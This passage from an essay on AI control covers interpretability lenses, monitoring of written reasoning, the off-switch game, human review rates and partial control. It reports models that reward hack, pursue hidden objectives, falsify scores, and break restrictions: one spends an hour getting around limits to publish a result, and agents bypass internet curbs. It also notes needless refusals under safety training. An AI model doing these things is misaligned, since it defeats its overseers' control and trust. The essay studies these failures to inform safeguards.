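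Larger models are much harder to explain. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried to explain a model's answers using attribution graphs, which show how features inside the model influence one another and its answer to a particular prompt. They said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they highlighted were successes. Even a successful graph explains only the model's answer to that prompt.

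A newer method, the Jacobian lens, gives up much of this detail to cover more ground. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words the activity at one layer of a model makes it more likely to say, now or later. Activity at a layer is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measure how small changes in h affect the model's final layer, average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts, and store it as a matrix, J. They then calculate

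word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the model's own last step for turning activity into scores for words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words form a short, readable list. Averaging separates concepts that the model is generally ready to talk about from those that happen to affect its next word in one context.

The listed concepts often affect the model's answers. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the list, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. If the researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answers 6 instead of 8. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

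Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models that developers had deliberately made misaligned. In one that had learned to reward hack, words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared near the top of the lens's list as the model began to answer 40 ordinary coding prompts. Essentially none appeared in an unaffected model. A second model had a hidden objective of pleasing the biased systems that graded its answers, and the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on simple arithmetic questions. Neither word appeared with an older version of the method.

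The researchers knew what was wrong with both models and chose which words to count accordingly, so these results are good evidence that the lens can screen for a known fault, and weaker evidence that it would reveal an unknown one. But in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the word "manipulation" appeared while the model was falsifying a score, and nobody had planted that tendency.

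The same research gives an example of the indirect influence that *Emergence and Control* expects developers to rely on, though it used training examples instead of rewards and punishments. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write good answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They did not train it on the tasks themselves. On a test in which an agent that had fabricated a software bug had to report on its progress, the dishonesty score still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, without any interruption. Concepts such as honesty had become more active inside the model. Suppressing the patterns for these and related words raised the score to 0.22, so they accounted for most of the improvement.

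The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, so the word "fraud" might appear whether a model is planning a fraud or trying to prevent one. According to Anthropic, the lens captures less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers removed that activity, Claude could still write fluently and recall facts, but it lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps. The lens is therefore most promising for detecting deliberate plans. It might completely miss a bad habit that had become as automatic as grammar.

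### Monitoring written reasoning

Most current agents write out much of their reasoning, which is far easier to read than their internal activity. This written reasoning was among the best evidence in the Hugging Face case, where many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. A monitor that read it in time could have stopped some of the agents without understanding their internal activity, provided the text reflected the considerations that led to the action.

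A model's written output does not always show what is happening inside it. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues forced Claude to begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the model's internal activity, but in 88% of cases Claude argued for the option without any objection. A model can also solve short problems without writing out the steps, as in the spider example. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor. A developer cannot assume that a monitor that works on one model will work as well on the next. If written reasoning becomes less informative, methods for reading internal activity will matter more.

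### What interpretability should aim for

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hoped for something like a medical scan that could reliably detect most problems in a model, and set a target of 2027, but feared that very powerful AI might arrive first.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took nearly the opposite view a month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of trying to explain networks through their smallest parts had produced little of practical use, and that such systems may be too complex for any explanation a person could understand. They preferred to study large-scale patterns of activity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues also moved away from complete reverse engineering, towards partial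 goals they could test on practical problems.

The evidence since then mostly favours partial aims. The Jacobian lens detected hidden objectives without tracing every connection that produced them, and it is closer to the large-scale methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to a neuron-by-neuron account. It is also a step towards Amodei's scan, but it has found faults its users already knew about, which is still far from finding most faults. The main doubt about partial aims is that people may judge success by the faults they can recognise and miss others.

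### Which understanding supports which control

Different forms of control depend on knowing different things.

| What people know | What it lets them do | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rough effect of an adjustment on something they can measure | Correct errors by feedback | The effect reverses, or the first error is irreversible |
| How often the model misbehaves in realistic tests | Decide whether the risk of using it is acceptable | The model recognises the tests, or changes afterwards |
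| Which internal patterns accompany a known fault | Screen models and raise an alarm | The fault is new, or leaves no such pattern |
| Which parts every circuit for an ability needs | Remove the ability | Further training restores it |
| What the agent is considering before it acts | Block a harmful action | The agent's reasoning does not show up where people are looking |
| What the barrier around the system allows through | Confine the system | The barrier has a flaw |

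The last row requires people to understand the barrier but almost nothing about the model. Developers can often simplify the barrier even when they can't simplify the model. A computer with no network connection, for example, is much simpler than the model running on it. OpenAI's test environment was more complicated, with shared software and several routes to the internet, and OpenAI's staff did not understand it well enough.

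These forms of knowledge can also make up for one another's gaps. A monitor that misses some plans is more useful when the agent can do only reversible damage, because people can undo the damage from the plans it missed. But a second method adds little protection if it fails for the same reason as the first. An agent that recognises tests and also knows how its monitor works may evade both.

Full understanding would be necessary for the much stronger assurance that an agent with broad permissions will never choose a seriously harmful action, even with nothing outside the agent to stop it. Nobody can give that assurance about a current frontier model. People can still use such a model, but they have to decide how much freedom to allow it based on what they do know.

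## What control costs in usefulness

The second supplement to the argument from emergence is that giving an AI system few permissions and approving each of its actions could make it safe, but would also make it much less useful. Usefulness means the system's value to the people it works for, including the value of what it does without asking at each step.

If the model, monitoring tools and reviewers stay the same, the model will complete less delegated work when people require approval for more actions, narrow its permissions or make it refuse more requests. Suppose an agent can do 200 tasks a day and a person must spend five minutes checking each one. The person can approve only 96 tasks in an eight-hour day, so more than half of the agent's potential work is lost. If a clearer summary of the agent's evidence shortens each check to two minutes, the person can approve all 200.

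The rule is the same in both cases, but with better technique it reduces usefulness much less. The trade-off between control and usefulness can therefore improve over time. Nobody has shown that it can never improve, which would take an argument about every technique people might yet invent. Some of the work that a check prevents would also have done harm, so completing less work is not always a loss.

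### When it pays to ask first

Russell's claim that a machine has a reason to defer if it is uncertain what people want comes from a small mathematical model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure how much the human would value a particular action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

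Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, switching off is worth 0, and the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. If the action has a 70% chance of being good, the expected values are

acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

asking first: 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking first | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
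| 0.10 | −17 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.45 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 8.89 | 0 |

With these numbers, asking is the best choice when the chance is between about 18% and 95%. Control adds a lot of value while the system is often wrong, but starts to reduce value once the system is more reliable than the person checking it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never makes mistakes, asking is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about the action's value. This guarantee no longer holds if the human can make mistakes. For example, they say an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger a big red off switch.

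They also derive a formula for the advantage of asking over the best alternative, for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's real value. So the robot has more reason to ask when it is very uncertain, and less when the human's answers depend little on whether the action is good.

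Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot can produce less value if its designer makes it doubt everything so that it always asks. The robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Excessive doubt reduces value more when the robot has more actions to choose from, because a robot that can't tell which of many actions is promising can't make a sensible proposal.

Misplaced confidence can reduce usefulness more. In the example, a system that believes it is right 99% of the time will act without asking. If it is really right only 70% of the time, it earns 1 per action when it could have earned 5.7. A system that believes it is right 70% of the time, but is really right 99% of the time, asks unnecessarily and loses only 0.81. The size of the loss depends on whether the system's confidence is justified, which is what people disagree about when they argue over how much autonomy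 an AI system should have.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model as a game in which nature chooses the action's value and only the human knows that value. With real agents, the person often knows less about a proposed action than the agent does. The model also assumes that the robot is designed to maximise value for the human. Emergent misalignment shows that training does not guarantee this aim in a real system.

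### Obedience and its price

The human makes only one decision in the off-switch game. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what its owner wants. The robot can then ignore an order that looks like a mistake.

They prove that if the owner sometimes makes mistakes, the best possible robot does better than one that follows every order. The robot gains from its own judgment only if it sometimes disobeys, so guaranteeing obedience means giving up that gain. As it learns more, the best robot obeys less, and eventually it follows an order only if the order is the best available.

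This result assumes that the robot has the right kind of model of its owner. A robot that books flights might assume that its owner cares only about price and journey time. Suppose the owner uses a wheelchair and orders a more expensive flight because that airline handles wheelchairs well. The robot can't represent this reason, so it treats the order as an error and books the cheaper flight. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something the owner cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant factors as well as the right ones was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than the blindly obedient robot.

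Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing factors. The robot obeys a first batch of orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had been the first it ever received. With an adequate model and the learning method they recommend, it would nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot that ran this test on its first ten orders avoided much of the damage. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

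### How carefully people check

The 10% error rate in the example is too low for human reviewers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably for safe actions, so the high rate is not alarming by itself. To test how people respond to unsafe ones, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

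These figures change the worked example considerably. If reviewers allow 97% of good actions and 86.4% of bad ones, and the action has a 70% chance of being good, asking them is worth about 1.6, hardly better than the 1 from acting at once. Requiring approval still takes the user's time, but it has lost most of its protective value.

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, sends each action to an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Even if it also wrongly blocked 10% of good actions, an illustrative rate, the action in the example would be worth about 5.6, and nobody would have to wait for a person's approval. The testers caught only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

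Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were working on someone else's code in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also claims that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but this evidence is weaker still, because teams that chose the feature may differ from those that did not. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that requiring more approvals does not always increase control.

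People are also tempted to switch off controls that annoy them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Users take larger decisions more seriously, and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Asking people about fewer, more important decisions may therefore give them more control for the same attention.

Experienced users seem to have moved in this direction on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage up to early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely switched from approving actions in advance to watching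 and stepping in. This works well when mistakes are reversible, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled across its customers' agents were irreversible.

Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. As evidence, it contrasts METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours with turns in real use, 99.9% of which lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic admits that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's estimate is also for tasks that the model completes only half the time, and few people would leave an agent alone with important work at that success rate, so some of the apparent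 overhang may just be sensible caution.

### Human review as a bottleneck

Reviewing finished work is less disruptive than approving each step, but it becomes difficult when AI produces work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of completed pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

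The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures suggest that the company could have handled roughly 1.7 times its earlier volume, instead of 3.1 times, if reviewers had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests and had commented on no more pull requests in total than they actually did. The company chose the extra output and gave up some of the human review.

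He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of changes that were later reversed declined slightly, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers warn that such measures miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They also count pull requests, which are only a proxy for useful work. The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may gain less.

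Reviewers elsewhere have reacted to AI-written code in different ways. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

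### The safety tax

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at other things, though it takes up no reviewer's time. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. They further trained an open model of 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. One set of examples contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and the other, SafeChain, contained longer reasoning.

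| Version of the model | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Short refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but it reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. SafeChain weakened its reasoning much less but left it giving harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. "Harmful" covers some mild cases, such as answering a request for a swear word in Spanish. Refusing such a request makes a model less useful without making anyone noticeably safer.

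Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, but only when developers train a model to reason first and to refuse afterwards. Other researchers have since tried to reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the methods it covered reduced the trade-off without quite removing it.

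Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated it. Their method trains for safety and reasoning together. At each step it calculates one change to the parameters that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, it replaces the safety change with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r,

which removes the part that would damage reasoning. In a model with only two parameters, suppose reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−3, 4). The method drops the −3 and moves the model by (0, 4).

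In tests of their own method, Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals without loss of general reasoning ability, in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their mathematical guarantee covers only small steps and the kinds of reasoning included in training. The corrected step is also shorter than the original, 4 units long instead of 5 in the example, so the model may learn safety more slowly. They reduce this shortening by choosing reasoning examples that conflict less with safety.

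Some training methods therefore do impose a safety tax, but there is no good evidence that its size is fixed. Chen and colleagues also corrected ten faults without a significant loss of general performance.

### Designs that limit autonomy

A developer can also limit the kind of system they build. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not increase with ability. A very capable model could still wait for a person's input at every step.

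The simplest such design is tool AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), using the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the user to decide whether to drive that way. Because the user must carry out each action, a tool AI is slower than one that acts on its own, and it can't take on work that nobody has time to carry out by hand.

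The writer Gwern Branwen objects in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools. An agent does not have to wait for a person, which is decisive in activities such as high-speed trading. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to perform learns more efficiently than one that cannot. Developers have turned many language models from tools into agents, which supports the first part of this argument. However, Branwen is predicting what people will choose, and a design can lose in the market even if everyone would be safer with it.

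Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes a less restrictive design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Many separate AI services would each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design computer chips. Even the development of better AI could be divided among such services, so people would get very advanced abilities without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. They would give up the convenience of one assistant that remembers everything and carries a project from beginning to end.

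The Hugging Face attack shows a problem with this proposal, because each of OpenAI's agents also had a bounded task. A narrow task is not enough if the services can communicate freely or obtain more resources, so something outside the services would have to enforce Drexler's limits.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", which would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. It could help researchers understand a disease, but people would have to run the experiments. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is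 too high.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail gives up much less usefulness, since agents can still do the work that the guardrail allows. Setting its threshold involves the same trade-off that reviewers face in the off-switch game, because a lower threshold prevents more harm but also blocks more good actions. If people use Scientist AI on its own, they need to resist turning it back into an agent, which a program could do by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and then carrying out that action.

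*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, so agents should stay at lower levels of autonomy. This limit would allow most current uses but exclude the jobs where full autonomy is most useful, such as research that runs overnight unsupervised.

### What developers gave up in 2026

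Measurements of the trade-off come mostly from ordinary software work. With their most capable models, developers had to make much larger sacrifices in 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on a problem for very long periods. Its persistence made it useful for mathematics, where it had disproved a well-known conjecture, but also made it harder to contain. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and in one case it spent an hour getting around its restrictions to publish a result that it had been told to post only internally.

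OpenAI paused internal use of the model, giving up all of its usefulness for a time. It then trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, pauses the session if something looks wrong and lets the user decide whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access with deliberately cautious settings, and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less.

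In this episode, the pause gave up usefulness for safety, while the training and monitoring apparently allowed more of both. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention by the model in the several weeks after its return. How reassuring that is depends on how good the company's monitoring was, and OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day after it belatedly noticed the agents behind the Hugging Face attack.

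OpenAI gave up a narrower range of uses with GPT-6 Astra, which it judged to have crossed its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This restriction leaves the model's other uses largely intact, but it also affects people who want to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

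Later in September, after an agent got past restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This pause was much broader than the one in August, when OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks.

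The last of these decisions may have sacrificed the most usefulness. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Nobody outside the company can say how useful the model would have been, so the loss can't be measured. But these choices show that developers do not always put usefulness first. They also show that the available controls were not good enough for OpenAI to release a restricted version it considered both safe and worthwhile.

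### Competition and the value of reliability

A developer that restricts its model bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. If a competitor offers a similar model with fewer restrictions, some customers will switch, and the world may be no safer. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would still keep its own safeguards more protective.

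Firms that use AI face similar pressure and pass it on to their staff. He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. An engineer in that position has little reason to insist on reading every line the tools produce. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that the usual tests also encourage autonomy, because they measure how accurately an agent completes a task alone and give no credit for asking a sensible question.

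But reliability is a large part of usefulness. Anthropic says that the autonomy that makes agents useful also creates new risks. Customers want that autonomy so that they can hand over a job and find it done properly. An agent that might delete a database needs constant watching, which uses up the time it was supposed to save. Better control can therefore make a system more useful by letting people delegate work they would otherwise do themselves. Claude Code's users gave it more freedom as they gained experience with it, and OpenAI let its own staff use the long-running model again only after improving its monitoring.

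Developers therefore have a commercial reason to improve control, at least where failures hurt their own customers. Competition for users gives them little reason to prevent failures that hurt other people, unless the user objects or the developer has to answer for the harm. For example, the agent that cancelled someone else's Pilates reservation had done its job from its user's point of view.

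## Whether partial control is enough for beneficial use

Premise 4 is that nobody can safely use a system they do not control for beneficial purposes. If this means complete control, every use of a current AI agent is unsafe, because nobody has complete control over one. But people do have partial control. For example, they can keep a system within limits without choosing each of its actions. Whether that is enough depends on what can go wrong in the part they do not control.

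### Yampolskiy's case against partial control

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He gives several reasons to doubt that partial control is enough. When humanity's existence is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". An AI system's effects, good and bad, grow with its capability, so a superintelligence's mistakes could be enormous. People may also get only one attempt at controlling the most dangerous kind of system, even if they get many with weaker ones.

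Although extinction either happens or doesn't, precautions can make it less likely. One that reduced the chance from 10% to 1% would be well worth taking, even though few people would call the result safe. Yampolskiy's remark is therefore a good reason to demand a very high standard, but not a reason to think partial measures are worthless.

Yampolskiy also argues that people can't have both control and safety, whether they or a superintelligence make the decisions. People sometimes give contradictory or malicious orders, so a superintelligence that obeyed them could do great harm. If the AI made the decisions instead, people would no longer be in control, even if it treated them well. He doesn't think merging people with machines would help, because the human brain would slow the combined system down and eventually have nothing to contribute.

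People usually divide control over dangerous things, whereas the dilemma assumes that one side must have all of it. A pharmacist can refuse to fill a prescription that looks dangerous, and a bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer. Similarly, the public version of GPT-6 Astra follows most instructions but refuses advanced hacking requests. Nobody knows whether people could divide control with a superintelligence this way, but with weaker systems it can be much safer than giving either side all the control.

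### Keeping a chaotic system within bounds

Simple feedback can control the width of a whirlpool, which counts against meanderingmoose's claim that partial control is as hard as total control. Physicists have also studied a harder case, in which random disturbances push a chaotic system towards disaster.

*Partial control of chaos* (Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán, 2018) reviews a method for systems that are chaotic for a while and then escape into some other behaviour. Partial control prevents the escape but lets the chaos continue. In one ecological model, the escape means that a species dies out. In a thermal pulse combustor, a burner that works more efficiently when it is chaotic, it means that the flame goes out. Forcing the burner into a regular rhythm would control it more completely but make it less efficient.

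At each step, the system follows the equation

next position = f(position) + disturbance + correction,

where f is the system's own rule. Both the disturbance and the correction have a maximum size, and the controller sees the effect of the disturbance before choosing the correction. Surprisingly, the corrections can be smaller than the disturbances.

For example, suppose the system is safe between 0 and 6, and at each step it moves to three times its distance from the nearer end of that range. From 3 it would jump to 9 and escape, but from either 1 or 5 it moves to 3. A disturbance then shifts it by up to 3 in either direction, and the controller can shift it by up to 2. The disturbance leaves the system within 2 of either 1 or 5, so the controller always returns it to whichever is nearer.

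| Disturbance | Position after the disturbance | Correction | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | −2 or +2 | 1 or 5 |
| +1 | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| +3 | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The system never leaves the safe range, even though nobody can predict whether it will be at 1 or 5 after the next step, and it could follow more than a million different paths over 20 steps.

Capeáns and colleagues call a collection of points like 1 and 5 a safe set. From any point in it, the controller can bring the system back to the set after any permitted disturbance. To find a safe set, a computer starts with the whole region and repeatedly deletes the points from which the controller could not return the system to one of the remaining points. For the Hénon map, a well-known chaotic formula with two variables, corrections of up to 0.18 were enough against disturbances of up to 0.3.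 With even slightly weaker corrections, there was no safe set, so the controller could not guarantee keeping the system in the region.

The guarantee covers deliberate disturbances as well as random ones. *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control* (Das, 2015) mentions a three-species model in which the method prevented extinction even when the researchers chose the disturbances to cause an escape. This is encouraging for anyone trying to confine a strategic system, provided the system can't exceed the assumed limit on disturbances, but an AI agent with a new ability might exceed it.

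These results show that partial control can take much less force than meanderingmoose's claim suggests, though the claim is closer to right about the knowledge needed. Das points out that partial control requires knowing the system's rule, while the method of Ott and colleagues can hold a system in a chosen orbit without it. For the Hénon map, the computer had to check a grid of nine million points. The rule can be slightly wrong, because Capeáns and colleagues count modelling errors as part of the disturbance, but the errors must stay within the disturbance limit. The system must also start inside the safe set, although *Beyond partial control* (2021) extends the method to any starting point in the region.

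Nobody has such a rule for an AI agent. The nearest equivalent is a barrier that people understand well enough to know what it will let through.

### Between trusting the system and checking everything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a practical case for partial control in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think discussions of control concentrate too much on two extremes, aligning a system so well that it can make all the safety decisions and having a person approve everything it does. They prefer methods in between, many of which engineers already use:

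- Least privilege gives a system access only to what its task requires.
- A circuit breaker stops the system when it crosses a preset threshold.
- A fail-safe puts it into a harmless state when something breaks.
- Reversible actions let people undo its mistakes.

None of these methods requires anyone to predict the system's next action. They are meant to stop a capable system from acquiring dangerous power, so that people do not have to rely on its benevolence. But such restrictions can fail, as the one around OpenAI's agents did.

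Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they expect AI will not be much more capable than people using AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to an earlier test of whether AI could persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. If they are wrong about persuasion, safeguards that depend on a person refusing are much weaker than they appear.

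They also expect companies to want control because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo has been cautious and has the best safety record, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. This example depends on regulators who could withdraw the licence and on crashes that everyone could see. Both conditions may be missing when an AI agent quietly harms someone other than its user.

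### Whether complete control is desirable

The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, questions the assumption that more control is always better. He describes several dimensions of control, including whether a thing follows a person's wishes, how well the person understands it, and whether they can monitor it, intervene and stop it. Someone may have much control in one respect and little in another, and control may be divided among several people.

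The value of control also depends on what someone controls. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, and Nyholm suggests that an organisation's control over its AI tools can be a form of self-control, because the organisation acts through them. But complete control over another adult, with slavery as the extreme case, is wrong in itself. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have the kind of mind that would make them persons. However, a robot that looks and behaves like a human can represent one, so a wish to control it completely may be objectionable because of what it symbolises, even if it doesn't wrong the robot.

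This creates a dilemma, since giving up control of such a robot could be unsafe. Nyholm mainly advises against building humanlike robots without a very strong reason.

The dilemma is much less severe if people aim for considerable control instead of complete control. An employer can check an employee's work and stop a dangerous procedure, but has no right to dictate her religion or how she spends her evenings. This limited authority is usually enough to get the work done safely, and it isn't considered slavery. People could similarly confine a humanlike robot to its job and keep the ability to stop it, without dictating everything it does. They would have little reason to want more control, because a machine that needed detailed direction would save them hardly any work. If the machine were a person, however, the comparison would understate the ethical problem, because an employee, unlike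 the machine, can resign.

### When a small chance of failure is acceptable

Partial control leaves some chance of failure, and repeated use increases it. If a system has a chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of failure per use | At least one failure in 10,000 uses | At least one failure in 1 million uses |
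|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |

Whether these chances are acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose an agent that books train tickets makes a mistake once in 10,000 bookings, and each mistake costs $500 to fix. Mistakes then cost an average of 5 cents per booking. If the agent saves its users a dollar's worth of time per booking, it is well worth using, even though it will sometimes make mistakes.

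The average outcome is a poor guide if a single failure could kill everyone. If each use had a one-in-a-million chance of such a failure, 10,000 uses would carry a risk of about 1%. The failure would end all the benefits and leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Almost no benefit, including cheaper tickets, could justify that risk.

Tests can't easily show that a system is safe enough in such a case. It takes about 3 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. To keep the total risk below one in a million over a million uses, the failure rate per use would have to be below one in a trillion, which would take about 3 trillion trials to show. People would therefore need a reason to think the failure impossible, such as the system having no means of causing it.

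Agents with the same average success rate can also differ in how risky they are. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. For example, two agents might each succeed at 99% of their tasks. If one fails only on handwritten forms, people can give those forms to someone else, but if the other fails at random, they have to be ready for a failure on any task.

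Premise 4 is therefore false for the many uses in which people can limit and repair the harm. It is much more plausible for the kind of system Yampolskiy has in mind, which could do irreversible harm on a huge scale.

### How bounded harm can grow

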